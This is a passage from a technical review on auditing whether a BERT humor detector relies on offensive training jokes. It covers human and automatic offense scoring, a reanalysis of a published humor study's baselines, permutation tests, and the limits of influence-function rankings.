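Other datasets use coarser scales. The Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social media posts, has three labels: 0 for not offensive, 0.5 for possibly offensive and 1 for offensive. These labels record how sure a rater is that a post is offensive, not how offensive it is, so a crude joke about blondes and a call for violence could both get a 1.

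In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) scored the offensiveness of 6,000 Reddit comments using best-worst scaling instead of a rating scale. Raters see four comments at a time and pick the most and the least offensive. If a rater who sees comments A, B, C and D picks A as the most offensive and D as the least, that settles five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of B and C open.

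Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set, which makes 48 judgments per comment. A comment's score is the share of judgments in which people picked it as most offensive minus the share in which they picked it as least offensive. A comment picked 30 times as most offensive and 6 times as least offensive scores (30 − 6)/48 = 0.5. The scale runs from −1 for the most supportive comments to 1 for the most offensive, with neutral comments near the middle.

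To test the reliability of the scores, Hada and colleagues randomly split the judgments of each set into two halves, computed scores from each half and correlated them. The average correlation over 100 splits was 0.88. Comparisons also reduce the effect of desensitization, because a rater who has read several vile comments may no longer find a moderately offensive one offensive but can still tell which of two comments is worse. The HaHackathon ratings lacked this safeguard, although raters saw about ten jokes at the expense of some group in every batch.

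Best-worst scaling only scores comments relative to the rest of the collection, so the rudest comment in a mild set would score close to 1. Relative scores are enough for an audit, which only compares training texts with one another. Divided opinion is still a problem, because a comment picked as most offensive in half the judgments and least offensive in the other half scores 0, the same as a comment nobody picks. Applying the same design to the 1,529 training texts in Li's thesis would take about 18,000 judgments.

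### Automatic scores

Many researchers have avoided this expense by using the Perspective API, a free online service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active only until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February, so someone starting an audit now cannot sign up.

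*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API and describes several problems that would affect an audit. The API's score is the model's confidence that a text is toxic, calculated as if half of all texts were toxic. A joke that scores 0.9 is therefore not necessarily more offensive than one that scores 0.6, and the average score of the top ten examples is hard to interpret.

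Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a large benchmark with a later version, about 10,000 texts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number rated toxic fell by 49%. An auditor who scored the baseline before such an update and the influential examples after it could have found a difference in offensiveness that came entirely from the update.

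The most worrying problem for an audit based on influence scores is that individual words can raise an offensiveness score. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Influential examples often share words with the test text, so for a harmless test joke about a gay man, the top-ranked training jokes may contain the word "gay". If the scoring model gives higher scores to text with that word, the audit would find offensive influential examples even if all of the jokes were harmless.

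Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve a record of them. They recommend using these scores only to compare with earlier results. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights.

None of the replacements they examined met all their requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published. Its developers warn that it treats profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent, which is a serious weakness for scoring jokes. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and the company can change the model behind it without changing its name.

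Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that judge a text against a written policy. An auditor could instruct such a model to look for contempt toward women and ignore swearing. The resulting score would suit a humor audit better than a general toxicity score. But two auditors who word the instruction differently may get different scores, so each has to publish the exact wording along with the model version and settings.

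Jokes may be difficult for language models to rate because the offense is often indirect. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection* that ChatGPT, without training for the task, has had trouble with toxicity expressed through metaphor, sarcasm or irony. They rely on a 2024 analysis of comments on the software site GitHub, so current models may have less trouble. An auditor can check this directly by having a language model rate a few hundred jokes from HaHackathon and comparing the results with the human scores.

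The HaHackathon competition included a similar check on trained classifiers. Teams built models to predict the offense scores of new texts, and Meaney and colleagues measured each model's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. The best system's error was 0.41 points overall, but 0.26 on tweets and 0.76 on texts from the joke collection. Much of this gap arose because most tweets score close to 0, which makes them easy to predict. The gap shrank when the organizers compared samples with similar offense scores.

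Some errors followed a pattern: the top ten systems tended to give high offense scores to ironic jokes that the raters had found fairly harmless, such as a riddle about why black people eat fried chicken, whose answer is that it tastes good. Averaging over more jokes does not remove this kind of error. An audit could tolerate random errors, because independent errors of 0.76 would shrink to about 0.11 in an average over 50 jokes.

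### When the measuring classifier has learned a shortcut

A classifier that measures offense can itself rely on a spurious signal. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) found this while testing a chatbot at DeepMind. They used one language model to write questions meant to provoke the chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. When they also applied the classifier to the questions, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies.

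The cause was the order of speakers in the classifier's training data. The data consisted of dialogues in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive. The human always spoke first, so every human message was an odd-numbered turn, and odd-numbered turns were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as even-numbered ones. The classifier had learned to treat an odd-numbered turn as a sign of offense, and the generated questions were all first turns.

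Perez and colleagues added the word "Hello" as a turn before each question, which made the question the second turn. The share of questions flagged as offensive fell by a factor of 3.5, although the questions had not changed. The classifier's accuracy of about 85% on dialogues from the same dataset had not revealed the problem. Adding the word made the comparison fair by putting questions and replies in positions that the classifier treats alike, but it did not remove what the classifier had learned.

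A classifier trained on HaHackathon's offense scores could make a similar mistake. Texts from the joke collection usually have a setup and a punchline and are much more offensive than the tweets, so the classifier could learn to treat the joke format as a sign of offense. This may partly explain why the competition systems overrated the offensiveness of ironic jokes, though words like "black" are an equally plausible cause. An auditor can check whether the classifier relies on the joke format by scoring harmless riddles. If they get high scores, the classifier will mark influential examples as offensive whenever the humor detector relies on other riddles, even if the detector uses only their format. The same test would be useful for the sexism classifier that the humor study applied to texts about gender.

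### How raters' norms pass into classifiers

Even without such a shortcut, a classifier reproduces the judgments of the people who labeled its data. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) tried to measure this with about 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Ten people had rated each comment for toxicity. The researchers trained ten simple classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix. Each classifier used only the words and word pairs in a comment.

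The raters' norms affected the classifiers. The most offensive terms generally had more weight in the classifiers trained on men's ratings, and men had rated the comments slightly more toxic than women had. But the two groups of classifiers caught similar shares of the toxic comments. Those trained on men's ratings caught 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of those that women considered toxic. Those trained on women's ratings caught 47% and 43%, respectively.

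The results therefore depended more on whose ratings counted as correct in the test than on whose ratings the classifiers had learned from. In the figures Binns and colleagues report, the classifiers missed more of the comments that women found toxic and did about equally well for both genders on the acceptable ones. This differs from their conclusion that both kinds of classifier wrongly flag more comments that women find acceptable. The classifiers trained on the balanced mix caught more toxic comments in all three tests.

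Women rated Wikipedia comments as slightly less toxic than men did, but rated HaHackathon jokes as slightly more offensive. The questions and texts differed. The Wikipedia raters judged whether a comment would make them want to leave a discussion, and many of the most offensive HaHackathon texts were jokes about women and minorities. To correct for an unbalanced group of raters, an auditor therefore has to compare men's and women's ratings of the texts in question rather than assume that women always give higher scores.

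## The humor study and whether its comparison holds

Li and colleagues published the humor study as a nine-page workshop paper, and several supporting results appear only in Li's thesis. Both the paper and the thesis compare the offense scores of the influential examples with the average of the whole training set. This comparison is questionable because the humorous texts in that set are probably far more offensive than the others.

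### The data and the procedure

The study used the Gender Humor Dataset, a subset of HaHackathon. To build it, Li and colleagues searched HaHackathon for keywords its organizers had listed under sexism, such as "she", "woman", "mother", "girl" and several insults. They also included texts without these keywords, and made humorous and non-humorous texts equally common in both groups. The training set has 766 humorous and 763 non-humorous texts, and the test set has 190 humorous and 193 non-humorous texts.

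The balancing does not cover offense, so the humorous and non-humorous halves can still differ in how offensive they are. In one humorous text about gender, a man says "You look nice today!" and a woman asks if she didn't look nice yesterday. A non-humorous text about gender explains why women have affairs.

Offense scores in the training set average 0.64 and go up to 4.7, with most texts near the bottom of the scale. The scores cover every kind of offense, and some texts have nothing to do with gender, such as a request for advice on mattresses. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a text is sexist.

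Li and colleagues trained two detectors from BERT-base, one by fine-tuning and one by prompting, each with three passes through the data. They drew 50 test texts at random, which would give about 25 with each label. For each one, they ranked the training examples by influence score and looked up the offense scores of the top 10, 30 and 50. They repeated the analysis with 128 randomly chosen training texts, and Li's thesis adds results for 16. The figures for these small sets are averages over three runs.

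### What the study found

The table gives the average offense score of the most influential examples, separately for humorous test texts and the others.

| Training texts | Examples | Fine-tuning, humorous | Fine-tuning, other | Prompting, humorous | Prompting, other | Whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,529 | Top 10 | 1.39 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 1,529 | Top 30 | 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
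| 1,529 | Top 50 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 128 | Top 8 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 128 | Top 16 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.49 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 128 | Top 32 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 16 | Top 2 | 1.44 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 16 | Top 4 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 16 | Top 8 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

With the full training set, the examples that supported humorous predictions were more offensive than average, and those that supported non-humorous predictions were less offensive. Both differences grew toward the top of the ranking. The scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.82 to 0.96 for humorous test texts and 0.30 to 0.69 for non-humorous ones.

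With 128 training texts, the fine-tuning results for the top 16 and the top 32 are identical, including the standard deviations. This is probably a copying error, which would make at least one of those rows unreliable.

To measure sexism in particular, Li also trained a BERT classifier on 4,331 tweets from a collection in which half are labeled sexist. The classifier flagged 21% of the humor training set as sexist. Among the ten most influential examples for the fine-tuned detector, the classifier flagged 38% for humorous test texts and 17% for the others. For the prompted detector, the figures were 33% and 20%.

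Li and colleagues concluded from the offense scores that, in these detectors, "offensive content contributes to the presence of humor." They called this undesirable because the training set also contains harmless jokes that the detectors could have learned from. In the abstract, they wrote more cautiously that models "could" rely on offense.

With 128 training examples, they preferred prompting to fine-tuning, because the influential examples for non-humorous test texts stayed at or below the average offense score. With the full training set, Li preferred fine-tuning and described the prompted detector as "less sensitive" to gender-biased examples. Both recommendations assume that offensive examples should rank as the most influential for humorous texts, so a ranking with fewer of them has missed something. But a lower offense score among the influential examples could also mean that the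 prompted detector relies less on offense. Distinguishing between these explanations would require independent evidence of which examples influenced the detector.

### Why the overall average is the wrong baseline

A detector that does not use offensiveness at all could produce the same pattern. Training on any humorous text tends to make a detector more likely to predict "humorous", so the examples that support a humorous prediction are mostly humorous. If humorous training texts are more offensive than the others, the influential examples for humorous test texts will be more offensive than the overall average, and those for other test texts will be less offensive.

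The fair comparison is with the same-label baseline, calculated over the 766 humorous training texts for humorous test texts and over the remaining 763 for non-humorous ones. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports either baseline. Meaney and colleagues don't report them for HaHackathon either; they report only that 5,754 of the 10,000 texts had an offense score above 0.

An unofficial copy of the HaHackathon training data, *humor train*, gives a rough idea of the gap. Among its first 100 texts, the 60 humorous ones have an average offense score of 0.66, and the other 40 average 0.07. Eleven of the humorous texts contain one of the gender keywords, counting "girlfriend" as "girl", and these eleven average 1.04. Li and colleagues found almost the same average, 1.02, for the prompted detector's top ten, though an average of eleven texts is very imprecise.

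Part of this gap comes from how the organizers chose the texts. The questionnaire probably widened it, because raters who saw no humor in a text weren't asked the offense questions. All 40 non-humorous scores in the sample are multiples of 0.05, as averages over 20 raters would be. So the missing answers probably counted as 0, which lowers the scores of non-humorous texts.

### Estimating the missing comparison

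The published figures allow a rough check that isn't in the paper or the thesis. Let h be the average offense score of the humorous training texts and n that of the others. The two groups are almost the same size, so the overall average of 0.64 is halfway between h and n, and

h + n ≈ 2 × 0.64 = 1.28

If all influential examples have the same label as the test text and offense has no effect on the ranking, the average for humorous test texts should be about h and the average for the others about n. We don't know h or n, but the two averages should add up to about 1.28. By the same reasoning, the two shares of texts that the sexism classifier flagged should add up to 2 × 0.21 = 0.42.

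| Examples | Offense, fine-tuning | Offense, prompting | Share flagged as sexist, fine-tuning | Share flagged as sexist, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 1.84 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Top 30 | 1.76 | 1.19 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Top 50 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Expected if offense has no effect | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the prompted detector, the offense scores add up to slightly less than expected from random draws of texts with the right label, so they can be explained without any reliance on offense. For the fine-tuned detector, the sums are about 0.5 higher than expected, so its influential examples are more offensive than random draws would be.

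The assumption that every influential example has the same label as the test text is too strict, but the check doesn't need it. Let p be the share of same-label examples for humorous test texts and q the share for the others. If offense has no effect on the ranking, the two expected averages are

humorous test texts: p · h + (1 − p) · n

other test texts: q · n + (1 − q) · h

Their sum is h + n + (p − q)(h − n). When p and q are equal, the last term is zero and the sum is again 1.28, no matter how many examples are mislabeled.

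This also accounts for the reported trend. If examples near the top of a ranking are more likely to share the test text's label than those further down, the average for humorous test texts should rise toward the top and the average for the others should fall, while the sum of the two stays about the same. For the fine-tuned detector, the difference between the averages grew from 0.55 in the top 50 to 0.94 in the top 10, but the sum rose only from 1.77 to 1.84.

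If n, the average for non-humorous texts in the Gender Humor Dataset, is 0.07, as in the sample from *humor train*, then humorous texts average about 1.21. The prompted detector's top ten would then be consistent with a ranking unaffected by offense, in which roughly 85% of the examples share the test text's label.

The fine-tuned detector's top-ten average for humorous test texts is 1.39, which is 0.75 above the overall average but only 0.18 above 1.21. About three quarters of the apparent excess would therefore come from the label. Offense scores can't be negative, so h can't be much higher than 1.28, and some excess remains whatever the true value of n is.

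### How much the fine-tuning result can bear

The excess for the fine-tuned detector could still be partly due to chance. Its size relative to random variation depends on how many different training texts the averages include, and the study doesn't report that number. The 25 or so lists for humorous test texts may overlap heavily, since some training texts influence many predictions.

In the worst case, all the lists for one label are identical, so each top-50 average comes from only 50 texts. If the reported standard deviations describe individual texts, and the texts are treated as independent draws, the sum has a standard error of about 0.16. The excess of 0.49 is three times that, which is unlikely to be chance. For the top 10, the standard error would be 0.36, and the excess would be only about one and a half times the standard error. If the lists overlapped less, both results would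 be stronger.

A difference between p and q could also explain the fine-tuned detector's top-50 averages. With h = 1.21 and n = 0.07, the averages would fit if 96% of the examples had the right label for humorous test texts but only 53% did for the others. Nearly half of the texts that supported a non-humorous prediction would then be jokes, which would be odd for a detector trained on the full dataset. Counting the labels in the lists would show whether this is the case.

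Something like this probably happened with 16 training texts. The fine-tuned detector's influential examples were equally offensive for both kinds of test text, and Li suggests the detector may have given every text the same label. If it labeled every text humorous, and the influence scores were computed for the predicted label, as in the code Li adapted, humorous examples would rank first for every test text.

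The top 8 examples are half of the training set and average about 1.03, so the other half must average about 0.03 for the overall average to be 0.53. Eight jokes and eight serious tweets could easily have those averages, so the result may show only that the ranking separated the two groups.

With 128 training texts, the sums are far above the expected 1.34 for both methods, at 2.08 to 2.26 for fine-tuning and 1.97 to 2.13 for prompting. The prompted detector doesn't show this excess with the full training set. But the random subsets may not have been balanced, and three runs are too few to average out the effect of a handful of very offensive jokes.

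The check also doesn't rule out that the prompted detector relies on offensive examples. The detector's top-50 standard deviations give a worst-case standard error of 0.13 for the sum, so the check could easily have missed an excess of 0.2.

A more basic problem affects any comparison of influential examples with others of the same label. Once a detector has learned that insults signal humor, it classifies offensive jokes correctly and with confidence. Their loss and gradients are then small, so their influence scores tend to be small too. Offensive jokes may therefore be scarce at the top of the ranking even when the detector has learned this shortcut thoroughly.

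One detail in the paper may be an example of this. Li and colleagues report a maximum offense score of 3 among the 30 most influential examples for humorous test texts, but the training set contains 46 texts with scores above 3.5. If that maximum is for individual texts rather than averages, none of those 46 was among the top 30 for any humorous test text. Either the detector did not particularly rely on the most offensive jokes, or it had already learned them so well that they no longer ranked among the most influential examples.

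### What the sexism classifier adds

The sexism classifier gives a different result for the prompted detector. According to its labels, the influential examples contain more sexist texts than expected under both methods, with sums of about 0.53 and 0.55 instead of 0.42. This could mean that the prompted detector relies on sexism in particular, and that this doesn't show in the general offense scores because they also cover jokes about race, religion and other topics.

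It is also weaker evidence than the human scores. In the worst case, where all the lists for one label are identical, the standard error of the top-50 sums is about 0.09, which would be too large to clearly distinguish either excess from chance.

The classifier may also be unreliable. It was 86% accurate on tweets like those it had learned from. Li then tested it on the humor data, counting every test text with an offense score above 1 as sexist, and it was 81% accurate. But if a fifth of the test texts scored above 1, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate. Li doesn't report that share or how many of the offensive texts the classifier flagged.

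The classifier may also have learned to recognize the topic of women rather than contempt for them. The thesis's example of a sexist tweet is a claim that women should not be allowed to talk about sports on television, and its example of an acceptable tweet is about pancakes. If most of the training tweets differed in this way, the word "women" would predict the label well. The classifier would then flag harmless jokes about women, and a high share of flagged texts among the influential examples would show only that those examples were about women.

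An auditor could check this by running the classifier on the same dataset's non-humorous texts about gender, nearly all of which are probably harmless. If the classifier flags many of them, its figures are a poor measure of sexism.

### Other reasons why offensive examples might rank high

Even if the fine-tuned detector's excess is real, offensiveness may not be the cause. Humorous texts differ in many ways, and some of these differences correlate with offensiveness.

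The most obvious confounder is the source, because the texts from the joke collection are more offensive and also tend to have a setup and a punchline. If the detector treats this format as a sign of humor, these texts will rank high even if it doesn't rely on their offensiveness.

A modest preference for the joke format could produce the whole excess. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humorous texts from the joke collection have an average offense score of 2.0 and humorous tweets 0.5, and that 45% of the humorous training texts come from the joke collection. The same-label baseline is then 1.18. If 60% of the influential examples come from the collection, their average is 1.40, about the same as the average for the fine-tuned detector's top ten.

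One argument against this explanation is that jokes from the collection are easy to recognize, and easy texts tend to have small gradients, which should keep them away from the top of the ranking. The simple BERT detector that Meaney and colleagues built for comparison scored 0.99 on these jokes and 0.90 on tweets, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Part of this gap is misleading, though, because almost every text from the collection in the test set was humorous, so a detector could score that well by labeling every text humorous.

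Another possible cause is that some training texts have unusually large gradients, which can make them rank high for many unrelated test texts. An offensive text with strange wording could be one of them.

For non-humorous test texts, the fine-tuned detector's influential examples average 0.45 to 0.61, far above the 0.07 for non-humorous texts in the sample from *humor train*. If the detector used offense as a sign of humor, there would be no obvious reason for offensive texts to support its predictions that harmless, serious tweets are not humorous. The results make more sense if a few unusual texts rank high whatever the test text is.

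Li also added up each training text's influence scores over all 50 test texts. The workshop paper quotes one of the three texts with the highest totals, a joke that compares the penalties for hitting a dog and hitting a woman, and calls it obviously offensive. The joke has an offense score of 3.2. The thesis lists the two texts that ranked above it. One describes someone suffering in silence as a "classic Strong Black Woman" and has an offense score of 1.3. The other, a request for a home workout that needs only hand weights and a mat, scores 0.

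Li describes the top texts as longer and obviously gender-biased. The difference in length is easier to see than the bias. The three most supportive texts have 22, 37 and 28 words, while the three that most opposed the predictions have 5, 11 and 11. Six texts are too few to prove much, but they are a good reason to control for length.

The ranking may also reflect shared subject matter. A test joke about a girlfriend probably shares words with training jokes about girlfriends, and many of those in this dataset are offensive. The paper doesn't report how offensive the test texts were, so readers can't tell whether offensive training jokes mainly supported predictions about similar offensive jokes.

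### A better control

The first improvement is to publish the two same-label averages, the share of influential examples with each label, and the number of different training texts in the lists. This requires no new training or influence scores.

A stricter control compares each influential example with training texts that have the same label, come from the same source and are about as long. *humor train* has no source column, but the joke collection is public, so an auditor can search it for each text. Matching the examples on their loss at the end of training would also help, since texts with a high loss tend to rank high for reasons unrelated to offense.

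A permutation test can then show whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce. It works by shuffling the offense scores many times and checking how often the shuffled data gives a result as extreme as the real one:

1. Sort the training texts into groups by label, source and length. With two labels, two sources and three ranges of length, there are twelve groups, with an average of 127 texts each. Groups with only a few texts, such as non-humorous texts from the joke collection, may have to be merged across lengths.
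2. Compute the average offense score of the top 50 examples for all humorous test texts.
3. Shuffle the offense scores within each group, so that every text receives the score of a comparable text. Leave the influence rankings as they are, and compute the average again.
4. Repeat the shuffling 9,999 times. Count how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000.

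If 120 of the shuffled averages are at least as high, the result is 0.0121. This means a difference this large would turn up about 1.2% of the time if offense were unrelated to influence among comparable texts.

The shuffling also accounts for the overlap between lists. If one joke is among the top 50 for 20 test texts, its shuffled score appears in all 20 lists, just as its real score did. Treating each appearance as a separate observation would make the result look far more certain than it is.

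Two jokes matched on length and source can still differ in topic and wording, so a low value would not prove that offense caused the difference. Matching too closely is also a risk. If an auditor compares each sexist joke only with other jokes about women that use similar words, the jokes may hardly differ in offensiveness.

The auditor should also divide the humorous test texts into offensive and harmless ones and run the test on each group. If offensive training jokes rank unusually high only for offensive test jokes, the detector may be using offense as a cue, or it may be matching topics and vocabulary. If they rank just as high for harmless ones, offense in the test text can't be the reason, and a more likely explanation is the format of the jokes or a few texts with large gradients.

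## How far influence rankings can be trusted

A permutation test takes the influence rankings as given, so it can't show whether they are accurate. Researchers usually check a ranking by deleting training examples, retraining the model, and comparing the actual change in loss with the predicted change. The two agree closely for simple models but often don't for neural networks.

### Assumptions that neural networks break

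The influence function assumes a convex loss, a single optimum, and training that has reached it. The humor detector meets none of these assumptions. It has about 28 million trained parameters and only 1,529 training texts, so many different parameter settings probably fit the texts about equally well. Retraining without a given joke can therefore produce different detectors, depending on the starting parameter values, the order of the texts, and when training stops.

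In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the predicted and actual effects of training examples. They began with a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.51 without it. In another test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

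The correlation was lower for larger networks. On handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15 for both test images. The ImageNet version of ResNet-50 has 25.5 million parameters, about as many as the humor study trained.

In the smallest digit classifier, the scores were much more accurate for the top 100 training examples than for low-scoring ones, which helps an audit that examines the top of the ranking. But accuracy also depended on the test example. For ResNet-50 on a set of small color images, the correlation was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a median loss. Most randomly drawn test jokes will also have typical losses, so their rankings may be less accurate.

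Retraining is a noisy standard for checking influence scores. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one training image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and reexamined how researchers validate the scores.

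### What the scores estimate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five causes. Two are calculation errors, which come from treating a curved response as a straight line and from solving for the inverse Hessian only approximately. The other three, which accounted for most of the mismatch, are differences between retraining and what the formula describes. Retraining usually starts from scratch, while the formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters. Damping keeps that move short. And if the original training stopped early, retraining from the trained parameters also includes the effect of training for longer.

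Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that the scores do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If ŵ is the list of trained parameters and z the training example, the PBRF gives the parameters w that minimize

(1/n) · [D₁(w, ŵ) + … + Dₙ(w, ŵ)] − ε · L(z, w) + (λ/2) · ‖w − ŵ‖²

Each D measures how far the model's output on one training example has moved from its original output. The first term keeps the predictions steady, the second raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their original values. With cross-entropy, the first term amounts to training the model on its own original predictions instead of the labels.

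Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, from the training data of several networks that recognize handwritten digits. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the influence scores and three measures of each deletion's effect on test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
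| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

A high influence score for a sexist joke is evidence that making the trained detector unlearn the joke, while changing its other outputs as little as possible, would lower its confidence in the prediction. The score is much weaker evidence that a detector trained from scratch without the joke would behave differently.

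Later work has largely adopted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the resulting score as the exact influence on the PBRF. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as an alternative. The humor study used the original formula with a damped Hessian.

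### A test on language models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the humor study's, despite the shared surnames) tested influence scores on two language models with 7 billion parameters. In the task closest to text classification, the models named the emotion in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the most influential training example had the same emotion as the test sentence. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, because the five emotions were equally common. The gradient product and two kinds of influence function were right 27% to 44% of the time, while comparing the models' internal representations of the two sentences was right about 90% of the time.

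The test assumes that the most influential example must come from the same class as the test example, and the researchers did not check this by retraining. It also favors comparing representations, because a model's internal state at the end of a sentence probably encodes the emotion it is about to name. Still, scores that barely recover the label are unlikely to recover a subtler property such as offensiveness. Li and colleagues attribute the poor scores to errors in the inverse Hessian, to incomplete training, and to the possibility that parameters change a lot while the model's behavior changes little.

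### Variation between training runs

Two training runs on the same data can give different rankings. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two training images. One of these images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Across many runs, the top examples selected by influence functions and TracIn varied considerably. The humor study reports repeated runs only for its small training sets.

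Averaging the scores over several runs would help, but two examples with the same average effect can still affect accuracy differently. Suppose removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. A developer who retrains once would do better to remove the first, but one who retrains many times and keeps the best model would gain more from removing the second.

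Panda and colleagues therefore define influence as a hypothesis test. The test would involve training a detector many times with a group of jokes and many times without it, and recording the loss on a test text each time. If the two sets of losses overlap almost completely, the group's influence can't be distinguished from the randomness of training. If they barely overlap, its influence is strong.

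Training consists of many small, similar steps, so by a result like the central limit theorem, one number, μ, describes how easily runs trained with a group of examples can be told apart from runs trained without it. Telling them apart is as hard as telling a normal distribution centered at 0 from one centered at μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the group's absence in 26% of the runs trained without it if μ is 1, and in 91% if μ is 3.

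Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE algorithm estimates it in one. At each step, it compares the gradient products between the test text and batches that include the group with those for batches that don't. Successive steps are correlated, so the algorithm uses the differences between them to reduce the correlation. Its rankings were much more consistent across runs than those of the older methods. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it found training examples planted to steer the model's opinions.

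Because the method scores groups, an auditor could use it without ranking individual jokes. The auditor could put the 46 strongly offensive texts in the humor data in one group and 46 harmless jokes of similar length and format in another. A clearly larger μ for the offensive group would be evidence that the detector depends more on the offensive texts than on the harmless jokes.

### Why methods disagree

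Influence rankings can differ even when each is calculated exactly. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that influence depends on three choices: which behavior to measure, how to change the training data, and how the model responds to the change. They used a simple classifier of clothing pictures with a convex loss and a single optimum, so they could compute each version of influence accurately. Ranking examples by the effect of deleting them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight. The ranking for one further training step, which the gradient product describes, was almost unrelated to the inverse-Hessian ranking.

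Rankings also differed depending on whether influence was measured on the loss or on the model's raw output for a label. This is partly avoided in a humor detector, which has only two labels. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two raw outputs, so ranking by the loss or by that difference gives the same order. The auditor still has to choose the other parts of the definition to suit the claim, as with the choice between TracIn and leave-one-out retraining.

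*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared the rankings from 12 methods on seven language models and five text-generation tasks, with 1,000 training texts for each combination. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or word overlap. Methods that used the same kind of information tended to agree more, while the rankings from gradient-based and embedding-based methods were almost uncorrelated. The correlations were considerably lower than those Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found for BERT, so the methods may agree more on a BERT-based humor detector.

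They also checked how well one method's scores predict which of two training texts another method ranks higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same source of information. Gradient products predicted the pairwise choices of influence functions well, even though their full rankings were almost uncorrelated. This may be because the check fits a separate weight for each test text, and the weight can be negative. A method that exactly reverses another's ranking would then count as predicting it perfectly. In an audit, such a reversal would make supporting examples look like opposing ones.

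### Why the same examples top many rankings

An example with a large gradient can move the parameters so much that it ranks high for many unrelated test examples. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) listed the five most influential training pictures for each of 10,000 test pictures. The resulting 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different training pictures, and the model assigned their correct labels an average probability of just 0.51.

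Their remedy, relative influence, divides the score by the size of the example's overall effect on the model:

relative influence = (t · H⁻¹g) / ‖H⁻¹g‖

Here t and g are the gradients for the test and training examples, and ‖H⁻¹g‖ is the length of the parameter change that the training example causes. Relative influence is the influence score divided by this length. Suppose an oddly worded joke has a score of 6 and causes a parameter change of length 12, and an ordinary joke has a score of 2 and causes a change of length 2.5. The odd joke ranks first by influence, but the ordinary one ranks first by relative influence, 0.8 to 0.5. A second version divides the score instead by the square root of the training example's influence on its own loss.

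With relative influence, the lists contained 26,430 different pictures, and the average probability of the correct label rose to 0.93. Relative influence is especially useful for a humor audit because it is more likely to put offensive jokes that the detector has already learned well at the top of the list, while ordinary influence may miss them.

Ordinary influence can still help a developer looking for bad data find the few texts that affect every prediction. But those texts do little to explain why the detector called one particular joke humorous. If offensive examples stand out under ordinary influence but not under relative influence, a few unusual texts are a likely explanation.

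### Which layer to use

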